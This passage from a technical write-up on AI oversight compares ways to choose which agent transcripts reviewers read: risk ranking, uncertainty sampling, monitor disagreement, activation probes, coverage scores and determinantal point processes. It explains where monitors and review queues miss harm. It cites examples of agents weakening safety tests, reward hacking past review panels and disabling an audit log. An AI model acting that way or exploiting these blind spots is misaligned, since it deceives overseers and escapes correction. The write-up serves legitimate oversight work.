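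This is a real difference in what reviewers accomplish with their time, but the benchmark's design partly produces it. The kind of error determines the affordance used for ranking and largely determines whether the rules count an answer as repairable. Park and colleagues set the affordance values by hand, and when they raised both components of affordance by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (0.888 against 0.881 for risk alone). The advantage remained under smaller random changes, and also when they lowered the share of wrong answers to 5%, which is still a hundred times the base rate of the worked week. No human reviewers took part, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have managed to fix.

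#### Should ease of repair count?

The review-value queue left every scope distortion unread. This follows from the numbers that Park and colleagues chose:

| Kind of error | Affordance | Severity | Share left unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 78% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 63% |
| Distorted scope | 0.09 | 2 | 100% |

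If two answers take equal effort to review, one that certainly distorts the scope has a review value of 0.18, so it ranks below one with only a 20% risk of containing a wrong number. The errors that reviewers skipped were also among the more serious ones. Weighted by severity, the share of error left unread rose from 0.549 under risk ranking to 0.668 under review value. Park and colleagues report this as an intended trade-off, which is reasonable if the goal is to correct as many answers as possible before users see them.

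This is a bad trade-off for finding dangerous behaviour. Suppose an agent has been weakening the safety tests it was asked to write, and nobody yet knows how to stop it. The affordance is close to zero because the problem is new and hard to fix, but those are reasons to read the transcript. The experiment also gives no credit for escalating a problem, although telling the people who can pause the deployment or start an investigation is often the main thing a reviewer can do about a dangerous transcript.

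Affordance can still help rank a queue of dangerous behaviour if it measures how much a team gains by acting soon. For example, a leaked password that still works should be reviewed before one that the owner has already changed. But a team probably shouldn't give a transcript a low affordance just because its problem has no known remedy. The simplest way to avoid this is to set affordance to 1 for every serious kind of harm, which leaves risk × severity / cost.

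### Uncertainty sampling

Uncertainty sampling comes from active learning, a field of machine learning that studies which examples people should label to improve a model. In oversight, that model is the monitor. Its developers can train it on reviewers' verdicts or use them to find where its instructions are unclear.

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the monitor gives a transcript probability p of being bad, the entropy in bits is

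H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy measures the uncertainty about a reviewer's verdict. If p is the probability that a transcript is bad, entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99, where the verdict will nearly always be the expected one. A transcript that is almost certainly bad therefore has the same entropy as one that is almost certainly fine, so a team that chooses what to read by uncertainty alone will leave its clearest cases of harm unread. That is acceptable only if something else deals with them, such as software that blocks the account automatically.

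Ranking by risk and ranking by uncertainty can give similar orders when bad transcripts are rare. A calibrated monitor may then give few transcripts a probability above 0.5 of being bad, and below 0.5, entropy rises with risk. If no transcript scores above 0.5, the two rankings are identical. They differ only when the monitor rates some transcripts as more likely bad than not.

Labels for transcripts near 50%, where the monitor is most uncertain, may also be less useful for improving the flagging. If a company flags everything above 2%, a transcript at 50% will be flagged even if the monitor's estimate is slightly off. Labels near 2% may help more, because small corrections there change which transcripts reach the queue.

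#### Disagreement among monitors

Entropy also doesn't distinguish a monitor's lack of knowledge from true ambiguity in the case, since it is high for both. Using several monitors helps to separate the two. Suppose three monitors all give one transcript a score of 0.5, but give another transcript scores of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. The mean score is 0.5 for each transcript, so the entropy of the mean is 1 bit for each. But on the second transcript, at least two of the monitors must be badly calibrated or lack information that another one has.

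Mutual information measures this difference. It is the entropy of the mean score minus the mean of the separate entropies:

| Scores | Entropy of the mean | Mean of the entropies | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 | 1 bit | 0.52 bits | 0.48 bits |

The result is how much information a reviewer's verdict is expected to give about which monitor to trust. Suppose a team starts by trusting all three monitors equally, and the reviewer finds that a transcript is bad. If it is the first transcript, the trust stays at a third each, because every monitor gave that outcome the same chance. If it is the second, the team should shift its trust in proportion to the scores, to about 3%, 33% and 63%.

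A typical case of the first kind is an agent that deletes files when the log doesn't show whether the user agreed. A reviewer with the same log may be no more able than the monitors to tell, and the label will be a guess. The second kind could arise when only one monitor detected that a later command restored the files. A reviewer can settle that by reading the transcript.

Disagreement between monitors is more informative when the monitors are accurate and different from each other. Monitors from one model family may well share a blind spot and agree on the wrong answer, which is a reason to mix families, as Apollo Research suggests. Adding a poor monitor creates a lot of disagreement, but most of it comes from that monitor's errors. In *RH-Detect*, GPT-5 Nano spread its scores widely and flagged 35.3% of harmless transcripts at a threshold of 50 out of 100, compared with 2.2% for a Gemini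 model and 3.5% for a Qwen model. A queue of disagreements between GPT-5 Nano and the other two would consist largely of GPT-5 Nano's false alarms.

Whether uncertainty sampling improves a monitor faster than random labels do is a question for experiments, and the answer varies.

### Signals from inside the monitor

All these rankings depend on the score the monitor outputs. When a model judges an answer, its internal activations (the numbers it computes before its output) may hold more information about the answer than its verdict does. Gulati and Wunder tested whether that information helps choose which answers to review when people can review only a few.

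Gulati and Wunder had three open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, solve problems from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH. Each model then judged its own solutions, answering "yes" or "no". The researchers scored the solutions in two ways. The first score was the probability the model assigned to "yes", divided by the total for "yes" and "no". The second came from a probe, a small classifier that reads activations from the model's attention heads just before the model gives its verdict. They trained the probe on solutions they knew to be right or wrong, then compared the two scores on solutions not used in training.

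With a review budget of 5% of the answers, the probe found more of the errors in all six combinations of model and dataset. The gain ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and reviewers can read 50, the median gain means they read about seven more of the wrong answers.

The usual measure of detector quality is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given base rate, AUROC depends only on the average recall over all possible review budgets, from reading nothing to reading everything. A team that can read only 5% of answers has little use for an average that includes recall at 80%. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, AUROC didn't establish any difference between the two scores, yet at a 5% review budget the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more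 of the errors.

Suppose that in the worked week, one monitor puts 250 of the 500 bad transcripts at the top of the list and scatters the other 250 at random, while a second monitor scatters all 500 evenly through the top half. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. Reading the top 200 transcripts finds 200 bad ones with the first monitor but an average of only 0.2 with the second, because its top half holds 500 bad transcripts among 500,000. Anyone choosing a monitor for a review queue should therefore ask for its recall at the number of transcripts they can read, and treat AUROC as secondary.

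The probe's advantage is less certain outside the conditions of the study. When Gulati and Wunder trained it on one dataset and used it on the other, its AUROC fell for every model in both directions. The two set-ups also differed in numerical precision and in how long the model could write, so the change of dataset may not fully explain the drop. The probe also needs labelled errors from the kind of work it will be used on. These are easy to get in mathematics, but where only 0.05% of transcripts are bad, people would have to read about 200,000 random transcripts to collect 100 bad ones. The results also don't show whether the probe detects actual errors or the model's internal estimate of its own correctness, since the two usually coincide. The study did not consider an adversary who manipulates the answers or the scores.

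### Confident misses and near-copies

Risk ranking is the better rule for catching harm now, with adjustments for severity and reading time where they vary a lot. Uncertainty sampling is for improving the monitor, so its benefit is better review queues in future weeks. A team may want to use both, but they share two faults that combining them cannot remove.

Ranking by risk and ranking by uncertainty both put a bad transcript at the bottom of the list if the monitor confidently scores it as safe. A score of 0.001, for example, means low risk and an entropy of about 0.01 bits. Such cases may be typical of what monitors miss. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that a review panel cleared 33 of 505 reward hacks, 32 of them as honest and one as uncertain. Ranking by disagreement between monitors helps if another monitor gives the transcript a higher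 score, but not if they all make the same error.

This fault can also perpetuate itself. If the team trains the monitor only on transcripts from the top of the queue, the training data will include many corrected false alarms but no harmful transcripts that the monitor confidently rated as safe. The monitor will then raise fewer false alarms but keep missing the same kinds of harmful transcripts.

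The second fault is that near-copies get near-identical scores and can fill the review budget together. Failures do cluster this way. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for office work, describes an audit of 4,352 agent runs in which all four confirmed reward hacks came from repeated runs of one task. Under uncertainty sampling, if 200 transcripts contain the same ambiguous request and each has an entropy of 1 bit, their scores add up to 200 bits. But if they are all bad or all harmless together, reviewing one settles the rest, and the true total is 1 bit.

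With uncertainty sampling, reviewing in small batches and rescoring the pool after each one can keep copies of the same output from crowding the top of the list. A verdict on one copy should make the monitor more certain about the others, which moves them down. With risk ranking, rescoring can make the crowding worse, because confirming that the first copy is bad should raise the other copies' scores and push everything else further down.

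## Covering the range of behaviour with facility location

A coverage score rates the selected transcripts together, by how well they represent the pool under a chosen measure of similarity. Once the selection includes one of 200 copies of the same failure, the other 199 add almost nothing to the score, so a selection method that uses coverage can avoid sending reviewers all 200. Basic coverage scores also don't use the monitor's verdict, so a bad transcript that the monitor confidently rated as safe can still reach a reviewer.

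The best-known coverage score is facility location, named after the problem of where to build warehouses so that every customer is near one. For a pool V and a selection S, it is

f(S) = Σ_{i ∈ V} max_{j ∈ S} s(i, j),

where s(i, j) is the similarity between transcripts i and j. To calculate it, find each transcript's similarity to its closest selected transcript, then add these numbers up over the entire pool, including the transcripts that nobody will read. An empty selection scores 0. The similarities must not be negative, so a team that uses cosines has to rescale them or replace any negative ones with 0.

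### Ten transcripts by hand

Suppose a pool holds ten transcripts. An agent fixes failing tests in six (group A), writes documentation in three (group B), and changes who can access a server in one (group C). Each transcript has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.9 to others in its group, and 0.1 to those in other groups.

If reviewers read a single transcript from group A, it contributes 1, the other five in its group contribute 0.9 each, and the remaining four contribute 0.1 each. The total is 1 + 4.5 + 0.4 = 5.9. A transcript from B would score 3.5 and one from C 1.9, so a transcript from A is the best first choice.

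Adding a transcript from B then raises its own term from 0.1 to 1 and the terms of the other two transcripts in B from 0.1 to 0.9, a gain of 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.5. Adding C instead would gain 0.9. Adding another transcript from A would gain only 0.1, because A already has a representative.

| Gain from adding | Nothing selected yet | After A | After A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transcript from A | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
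| A transcript from B | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Reading A, B and C covers every group and scores 9.3 out of a possible 10. With only two readings, the best choice is A and B, which scores 8.4 but misses C, the single odd transcript. Three transcripts chosen at random would cover every group only 15% of the time and would miss C 70% of the time.

Every unread transcript also has a representative in the selection. If the reviewer finds something wrong in the transcript from A, the team knows which five unread transcripts to open next.

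With these similarities, the first reading from a group of m transcripts gains 0.8m + 0.1, so facility location picks from the largest group first, then the next largest, and so on. In a pool of a million with 200 readings, it would pick one transcript from each of the 200 largest groups. If the 500 bad transcripts of the worked week formed one group, reviewers would be certain to see one of them if fewer than 200 groups were larger, and would otherwise see none. A random sample of 200 would include at least one about one week in ten. If the 500 were one-off failures, each unlike anything else in the pool, facility location would pick them last.

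### Diminishing returns

If the benefit F of a selection could be any function, it might give one set of 200 transcripts a high score and every other set the same low score. Only an exhaustive search could be sure of finding that set. Facility location has two properties that rule out such a function.

The facility location function f is monotone, meaning that adding a transcript never lowers the score: f(S) ≤ f(T) whenever T contains everything in S. This holds because adding to a selection can't reduce a transcript's highest similarity to it.

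It is also submodular, meaning that a transcript adds no more to a larger selection than it would to a smaller one inside it. Formally, if T contains everything in S, and v is a transcript outside T, then

f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T).

To see why facility location is submodular, let b be the similarity between a transcript i and its closest selected transcript. Adding v raises the term for i by s(i, v) − b, or by nothing if v is no closer. For the larger selection T, b is the same or higher, so the increase is the same or smaller. This holds for every transcript in the pool, and therefore for the sum. In the table above, the gains never increase from left to right.

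Ranking by risk is the limiting case, in which gains don't shrink at all, so sorting is enough. The survey *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Bilmes, 2022) calls such scores modular.

### The greedy algorithm

The usual way to maximise facility location is the greedy algorithm. It starts with an empty selection, adds the transcript with the highest gain, recalculates the gains, and repeats until it reaches the review budget k. In the example, it picks A, then B, then C.

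The greedy algorithm doesn't always find the best selection. Suppose a pool holds three sessions of testing work, three of documentation work, and one that mixes the two. Similarity is 0.9 between sessions of the same kind, 0 between testing and documentation sessions, and 0.6 between the mixed session and every other. The mixed session has the highest score on its own, 4.6, so the algorithm picks it first. Adding any other session then raises the score to 5.6. One testing session and one documentation session would have scored 6.2, but the algorithm never removes a session it has already picked.

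Still, greedy can't do very badly. For any monotone submodular score that starts at 0, it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. Let S* be the best selection of k transcripts and Sᵢ the greedy selection after i steps. The gap between them is f(S*) − f(Sᵢ). The proof that Bilmes gives runs as follows:

1. If someone added all of S* to Sᵢ, the score would be at least f(S*), because f is monotone. Together, the k transcripts in S* would therefore close the whole gap.
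2. Because f is submodular, they can't gain more together than the sum of what each would gain alone. At least one of them would therefore close 1/k of the gap or more by itself.
3. Greedy adds the transcript with the highest gain, so its choice also closes at least 1/k of the gap.

Each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. The gap starts at f(S*), so after k steps it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × f(S*), which is less than f(S*)/e.

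In the ten-transcript example, the best score for three readings is 9.3, so the first step must gain at least a third of that, or 3.1. It gains 5.9, which leaves a gap of 3.4. The second step must gain at least a third of that gap, or about 1.13, and it gains 2.5. The third step gains the remaining 0.9.

According to Bilmes, no algorithm practical for large pools can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best value for every such score, unless P = NP (which would make a huge class of seemingly hard problems easy). On real data, the greedy algorithm usually does much better than its guarantee. In a paper on their software library *SUBMODLIB*, Kaushal, Ramakrishnan and Iyer (2022) note that greedy solutions often reach at least 90% of the best score.

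A selection can meet the guarantee and still be poor, so a team should hope for closer to 90%. With three readings, the proof gives a slightly higher figure of 70%, or about 6.5 in the example. Two transcripts from A plus C would score 6.9, which meets the guarantee but leaves out all of group B. Better guarantees exist for pools whose items overlap little, but they hardly help here because teams use coverage when the pool is full of near-copies.

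The greedy algorithm produces an ordered list, and the first 50 transcripts on it are the ones it would have selected for a budget of 50. If reviewers working down the list run out of time, they have still read a sensible selection. The list can also show how many transcripts reviewers need to read to reach a given level of coverage. In the example, they need two for a score of 8 and three for a score of 9.

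If the budget is measured in hours, the greedy algorithm can pick the transcript with the highest gain per minute of reading. As with review value, this is only a shortcut, but Bilmes describes a modified version that keeps a guarantee.

### Making it fast enough

The plain greedy algorithm recalculates the gain of every remaining transcript at each step. To choose 200 transcripts from a million, it calculates about 200 million gains, and for facility location each gain is a sum over a million transcripts.

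Lazy greedy makes the same selection with less computation because gains never rise as the selection grows. It keeps each transcript's last known gain as an upper bound and recalculates gains starting with the highest. After the first pick in the example, the old gains are 5.9 for each of the five remaining transcripts in A, 3.5 for each of the three in B, and 1.9 for C. Recalculating lowers the gains to 0.1 in A and 2.5 in B. C's gain can't exceed 1.9, so the algorithm picks a transcript from B without recalculating C's gain.

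That saves only one calculation in nine, but at the next step lazy greedy needs three calculations instead of eight. Near-copies make the early steps slow, since every copy of the first pick keeps its high bound until the computer checks it. Schreiber, Bilmes and Noble (2019) found that plain greedy spread across several processors can be faster for the first steps, so their software package *apricot* lets users switch to lazy greedy partway through.

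Mirzasoleiman, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2014) introduced a faster method, stochastic greedy, in *Lazier Than Lazy Greedy*. Each step draws a random sample of (n/k) × ln(1/ε) transcripts and adds the one with the largest gain. Here n is the size of the pool, k is the number of transcripts to be read, and ε is a small number that the team chooses. With a million transcripts, 200 readings and ε = 0.01, each sample has about 23,000 transcripts, and the whole selection takes about 4.6 million gain calculations, compared with 200 million for plain greedy.

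A sample of this size has at least a 1 − ε chance of including a transcript from the best selection S*. By the proof above, a random member of S* closes 1/k of the gap on average, so the best transcript in the sample does nearly as well as the greedy algorithm's choice. The guarantee falls from 1 − 1/e to 1 − 1/e − ε and holds on average over the random samples.

Kaushal and colleagues timed the methods on 500 artificial data points in ten clusters. Plain greedy took 3.93 seconds, stochastic greedy 1.17, lazy greedy 0.42, and a combination of stochastic and lazy greedy 0.41.

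Stochastic greedy can miss rare transcripts, which is a drawback for oversight. Any given transcript has about a 1% chance of never being sampled with ε = 0.01, and about a 10% chance with ε = 0.1. A one-off transcript also has to be sampled at a late step, after the large groups have representatives, or the algorithm will pick a transcript from one of those groups instead. Lazy greedy keeps every transcript as a candidate at every step, so it is the safer choice whenever a team has enough compute to run it.

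### The similarity matrix

Memory is often a tighter limit than time. A table of all similarities among a million transcripts has 10¹² entries, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. A table for only the 10,000 flagged transcripts from the week in the worked example takes up 400 megabytes and fits on a laptop, but the selection then represents only the flagged transcripts.

One remedy is to keep each transcript's similarities to its nearest neighbours and treat the rest as 0. Storing 100 neighbours for each of a million transcripts takes less than a gigabyte. *Leveraging Sparsity for Efficient Submodular Data Summarization* (Lindgren, Wu and Dimakis, 2017) reports that earlier researchers made the greedy algorithm 80 times faster this way with little loss of quality. In the ten-transcript example, dropping the similarities of 0.1 changes the gains slightly but not the picks.

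Lindgren and colleagues also worked out how many neighbours are enough. By their worst-case formula, guaranteeing half the best score with a million transcripts and 200 readings would take something like 40,000 neighbours per transcript, leaving aside a constant factor. But the formula covers even very awkward data, and a team can check its own pool instead. If a set of transcripts a quarter the size of the review budget includes at least one of the listed nearest neighbours of every transcript in the pool, the best selection under the shortened lists achieves at least 80% of the true best score. Lindgren and colleagues' data on roughly 7,000 movies met this condition. With 150 neighbours per movie, ten movies were enough to cover the rest, and the selection size was 40.

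Another remedy is to calculate similarities when they are needed instead of storing them all in a table. The computer then keeps only the embeddings and, for each transcript, its similarity to the closest one selected so far. This uses less memory but takes more time. A team can also split the pool by cluster or type of task and count only similarities within each part.

One can also sum over a random sample of the pool while still allowing any transcript to be picked. This works well for large groups, whose members will appear in the sample in the right proportion. Rare behaviour is likely to be missed, because with a 1% sample, a transcript like C has a 99% chance of being left out of the sum, in which case reading it adds nothing to the sum.

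### Outputs that arrive continuously

The greedy algorithm needs access to the whole pool of transcripts. A team that wants transcripts to reach a reviewer within minutes, or that is not allowed to store its users' data, has to decide on each transcript as it arrives. Streaming methods make these decisions in one pass.

The standard method is called sieve streaming, and Kazemi, Mitrovic and colleagues (2019) improved it in *Submodular Streaming in All Its Glory*. If OPT is the best possible score for k transcripts, the method keeps a new transcript only if its gain is at least OPT/2k. There are two ways this can end:

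- The selection fills up. It then holds k transcripts that each gained at least OPT/2k, so it scores at least OPT/2.
- The selection doesn't fill up. Every transcript of the best selection that the method rejected had a gain below OPT/2k, so adding all of them would gain less than OPT/2. The total would still have to reach OPT, so the current selection must already score more than OPT/2.

Nobody knows OPT in advance, so the method tries several guesses in parallel and returns the best result. This lowers the guarantee to slightly under half. The version by Kazemi and colleagues drops guesses as soon as they prove too low, and the number of transcripts it must store depends on the review budget but not on the length of the stream.

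The threshold makes the method likely to reject outliers. In the ten-transcript example with three readings, OPT is 9.3, so the threshold is 9.3/6 = 1.55. If C arrives first, its gain is 1.9 and the method keeps it. If any other transcript arrives earlier, C's gain is 0.9 and the method rejects it. In a random order, the method would keep C one time in ten, whereas ordinary greedy always picks it.

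*Data Summarization at Scale* (2018) describes another family of streaming methods, which swap transcripts in and out of a full selection. A new transcript replaces a selected one if the swap raises the score by at least 1/k of its current value. The guarantee is lower, at a quarter of the best possible score, and swapping is awkward when a reviewer may already have read the transcript being removed.

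Facility location sums over the whole pool of transcripts, so it can't be computed exactly before they arrive. The usual substitute for the pool is a random sample of earlier transcripts, which contains no examples of behaviour that is new this week.

A company that keeps its logs can avoid most of this by running the ordinary greedy algorithm at the end of each day or week. Companies already review most internal agent work after the fact, so a day's delay may do little harm, and the monitor can flag urgent cases for reviewers.

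### Other coverage scores on the same ten transcripts

Facility location adds up how well a selection covers each transcript. Other scores combine the same information differently and give different results on the ten transcripts.

| Score | First three picks | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Facility location | A, B, C | Large groups, then smaller ones |
| k-centre | A, then B and C in either order | Outliers |
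| Set cover, equal weights | One from each group, in any order | Whatever has its own label |
| Saturated coverage, α = 0.2 | A, B, another A | Large groups, repeatedly |
| Feature-based, square root | C, then A and B in either order | Extreme feature values |

#### k-centre

The k-centre score looks only at the worst-covered transcript:

min_{i ∈ V} max_{j ∈ S} s(i, j).

In the example, every selection of one or two transcripts scores 0.1 under k-centre, because at least one group has no representative. A selection with one transcript from each group scores 0.9. Adding C to A alone therefore doesn't change the score, while adding C to A and B raises it by 0.8. Because C adds more to the larger selection, k-centre is not submodular and the 63% guarantee doesn't apply.

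The usual method is to start with any transcript and repeatedly add the one least similar to everything selected so far. If distances obey the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), this guarantees that the largest distance from any transcript to its representative is at most twice the largest such distance in the best selection.

If A is chosen first, the B's and C tie for the next pick, each with a similarity to A of 0.1. If C were even slightly less similar to A, it would be chosen next, although B has three times as many transcripts. In a real pool, 200 transcripts chosen this way may be the 200 strangest, many of them probably corrupted logs or requests in rare languages. That is a serious drawback for ordinary monitoring, but it may be worth accepting where a single uncovered part of the pool could hide something serious.

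A related approach maximises minimum disparity, the smallest distance between any two selected transcripts, and ignores the rest of the pool. Kaushal and colleagues point out that scores of this type tend to select outliers, while representative scores such as facility location don't. Killamsetty, Evfimievski and colleagues (2023) observed the same difference in *MILO*, a method for choosing training data. Facility location selected more examples from dense regions, which were typically easier for a model to learn, while the disparity scores selected harder examples.

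#### Set cover

If a monitor has labelled each transcript with categories of behaviour, a team can ignore similarity and count the categories that the selection includes:

Σᵤ wᵤ × min(1, number of selected transcripts with label u),

where wᵤ is the weight of category u. With one label per group and equal weights, any two groups score 2 and all three score 3, so C is worth as much as A. With weights equal to the group sizes, the order is A, B, C again. The team can also set the weights by severity, which makes set cover the easiest of these scores to steer towards rare but serious behaviour. Its weakness is that a failure without a label counts for nothing.

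Labels are often uncertain, so the score can use probabilities instead. If one transcript has a 60% chance of showing a behaviour, reading it covers that behaviour to degree 0.6. Reading a second such transcript raises the coverage to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, a gain of only 0.24. If the categories are failure modes and the chances are independent, the sum over categories with equal weights is the expected number of distinct failure modes that reviewers will find. The 63% guarantee for greedy selection therefore applies to this number too, but only for failure modes that someone has listed, and only if the probabilities are right.

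#### Saturated coverage

In facility location, a transcript's closest representative is the only one that counts. Saturated coverage adds up a transcript's similarities to all the selected transcripts, but stops at a limit:

Σ_{i ∈ V} min( Σ_{j ∈ S} s(i, j), α × Σ_{j ∈ V} s(i, j) ).

The limit is a share α of what the transcript would get if reviewers read the whole pool. A transcript in a large group has many close neighbours, so its limit is high. With α = 0.2, the limit is 1.18 for each transcript in A, 0.70 for each in B and 0.38 for C.

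The first two picks are A and B, as before. For the third, a second reading from A adds 1.08 and C adds only 0.76, because the first reading left the transcripts in A just short of their limit. With α = 0.5, all three readings come from A. This can be useful when a group is too important to judge from one reading, for example when its members look similar but reviewers suspect that they differ. It is a poor way to find rare behaviour, partly because weak similarities add up. If α is as low as 0.1, one reading from A and one from B bring C to its limit, although C resembles neither.

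#### Feature-based functions

Feature-based functions work directly on measured features, such as counts of actions. They add up each feature over the selected transcripts, then apply a function that flattens out, such as the square root:

Σᵤ wᵤ × √(total of feature u in S).

Suppose each group has its own typical action, which occurs four times in each transcript from A and B and nine times in C. C is chosen first because it scores √9 = 3, while a transcript from A or B scores √4 = 2. A second transcript from A would add only √8 − √4 = 0.83 once one has been chosen, so the next two picks are one from A and one from B, in either order.

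These functions need no similarity matrix and, according to Schreiber and colleagues, can handle millions of examples. But the transcripts with the highest feature values may not be typical of any behaviour. When Schreiber and colleagues chose images of handwritten digits by the brightness of their pixels, the selection made a poor training set, probably because high values in rarely used pixels were mostly noise. With agents, raw counts would favour long transcripts, because an agent that works for longer does more of everything. Counting each kind of action at most once per transcript avoids this.

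Set cover, saturated coverage and feature-based functions are all monotone and submodular, so the greedy algorithm and its guarantee still apply. Sums of these functions with positive weights are submodular too. A team that wants to select for both typical behaviour and labelled categories can therefore add facility location to set cover and run the greedy algorithm once on the sum. It can also weight the transcripts in facility location by their risk scores without losing the guarantee.

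### A guarantee about coverage, not about harm

The 63% refers to the coverage score. In *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that includes facility location for choosing training data, Dong (2026) points out that the guarantee applies to the chosen function, not to the results of using the selection. Dong adds that coverage won't preserve rare behaviour unless the data or the score encodes it.

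Suppose one of the six transcripts in A also shows the agent turning off an audit log. If the similarity measure mostly reflects topic, this transcript is still 0.9 similar to the other five. All six are equally good first picks, so reviewers have a one in six chance of reading the harmful one. The greedy selection scores 9.3, the highest score possible with three readings, whether or not it includes that transcript. Reviewers will therefore probably miss the only harm in the pool even though the selection is optimal.

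If the measure gives more weight to rare actions, the harmful transcript moves away from A and becomes a group of its own. The pool then has four groups, of five, three, one and one, and four readings are certain to include the harmful transcript. With only three readings, it ties with C for the last one. No improvement to the algorithm could have done this, so a team should probably work on the similarity measure before trying to get from 90% to 100% of the best score.

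Coverage scores are also hard to compare between similarity measures. If similarity across groups were 0.7 instead of 0.1, which can easily happen when all the transcripts come from one coding agent, reading a single transcript from A would score 8.3 out of 10. Readers can't interpret a claim that reviewers "covered 83% of behaviour" unless they know how similar two unrelated transcripts are.

Before relying on coverage, a team can test its similarity measure by looking at the nearest neighbours of bad transcripts from past reviews. If the neighbours mostly show the same fault, reviewing one transcript can stand in for reviewing the others. If they are mostly harmless work on the same topic, a reviewer who reads one of them will learn very little about the bad transcript.

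## Selecting varied sets with determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over sets that makes sets of similar items unlikely. A team can use one to select transcripts at random while drawing sets full of near-copies less often than more varied sets of the same size. Unlike facility location, a DPP weights each set only by the transcripts in it, not by how well they represent the unread ones.

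Macchi introduced DPPs in 1975 to model fermions, particles such as electrons that never share the same state. *Determinantal point processes for machine learning* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) showed how to use DPPs to pick varied search results and to choose sentences for a summary. Both problems resemble choosing transcripts, because an item that repeats another wastes a place in the set.

### The determinant as a squared volume

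A DPP starts from a matrix L, known as the kernel, with a row and a column for every transcript in the pool. The entry L(i, j) is large when transcripts i and j are similar, and the diagonal entry L(i, i) reflects how much the team wants to read i. The probability of drawing exactly the set S is

P(S) = det(Lₛ) / det(L + I),

where Lₛ is the part of L with the rows and columns of the transcripts in S, and I is the identity matrix. Dividing by det(L + I) makes the probabilities of all possible sets add up to 1. For two transcripts, the determinant is

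L(i, i) × L(j, j) − L(i, j)²,

so a pair becomes less likely as its similarity rises.

Each transcript can be pictured as an arrow from a common starting point, where L(i, j) is the dot product of arrows i and j. For two transcripts, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram their arrows span. For three, it is the squared volume of a slanted box, and the same idea extends to larger sets. Arrows that point in nearly the same direction span a thin shape with little area or volume.

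Adding a transcript multiplies the determinant by the squared length of the part of its arrow that no combination of the selected arrows can reproduce. In the facility location example, one session mixed testing and documentation and had a similarity of 0.6 to each kind. If only a testing session has been selected, 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 of the mixed session's squared length remains. If one session of each kind has been selected, only 1 − 0.36 − 0.36 = 0.28 remains, because the two together account for most of what the mixed session contains. A score based only on similarity to the closest selected transcript would be 0.6 in both cases.

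The geometry also limits which similarities a team can use. If A and B have a similarity of 0.9, B and C also 0.9, and A and C 0, no three arrows have those angles, and the determinant is −0.62, which can't be a probability. Cosine similarities between embeddings never cause this problem, but pairwise ratings from a language model can, and so can setting the similarities of distant neighbours to 0 to save memory. With cosines, a DPP also can't select more transcripts than the embedding has numbers, so if each transcript is described by eight action counts, it can select at most eight.

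The basic DPP leaves the size of the set to chance, which doesn't suit a fixed review budget. Kulesza and Taskar (2011), in *k-DPPs*, solved this by considering only sets of size k:

P(S) = det(Lₛ) / (sum of det(Lₜ) over all sets T of size k).

### Quality and similarity

*Learning Determinantal Point Processes*, a 2012 paper, splits the kernel into two parts that a team can set separately:

L(i, j) = q(i) × s(i, j) × q(j).

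Here q is the quality of a transcript, the length of its arrow, and s is the similarity of two transcripts, the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Quality can be a risk score, a review value or the monitor's uncertainty. The determinant of a set is the product of its transcripts' squared qualities times the determinant of their similarity matrix.

Suppose a reviewer can read two of three transcripts. Transcripts 1 and 2 each have quality 2, and their similarity to each other is 0.9. Transcript 3 has quality 1 and a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others.

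| Pair | Squared qualities multiplied | Determinant of similarities | Determinant | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 16 | 0.19 | 3.04 | 28% |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 0.99 | 3.96 | 36% |
| 2 and 3 | 4 | 0.99 | 3.96 | 36% |

Ranking by risk would always pick the near-copies, 1 and 2. The 2-DPP picks that pair 28% of the time, and would never pick both if they were exact copies. This makes it better suited to finding new failure modes than to finding particular harms.

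A determinantal point process squares each transcript's quality score, so doubling the score quadruples the transcript's weight. A team that wants weights proportional to a calibrated risk can use the square root of the risk as the quality score. Even then, a transcript with a risk of 0.001 gets 1/500 of the weight of one at 0.5, so transcripts that the monitor wrongly scored as very low risk would rarely reach a reviewer. Setting a minimum quality score for every transcript would reduce this problem.

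Bıyık, Anari and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes*, control the balance by raising quality to a power γ. In the three-transcript example, the near-copies come up together this often:

| γ | Chance of reading both near-copies |
|---|---|
| 0 (similarity only) | 9% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 86% |

As γ grows further, the selection approaches risk ranking. *Multiple-criteria Based Active Learning with Fixed-size Determinantal Point Processes* (Zhan, Li and Chan, 2021) leaves out such a weight because the best value differs between datasets. But leaving it out amounts to setting γ to 1, which is sensible only if the scores are on a suitable scale. A team could instead try a few values and count the near-copies each one selects.

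### Drawing a set

There are far too many sets of 200 transcripts to list, but the 2011 algorithm of Kulesza and Taskar draws from the exact distribution without listing them:

1. Decompose L into eigenvectors, which are separate patterns of variation across the pool. Each has an eigenvalue that measures its strength.
2. Draw k of the patterns at random, with the probability of each combination proportional to the product of its eigenvalues.
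3. Pick a transcript at random, favouring those that the drawn patterns describe strongly. Then remove that transcript's direction from the patterns, which leaves its near-copies with little chance, and repeat until there are k transcripts.

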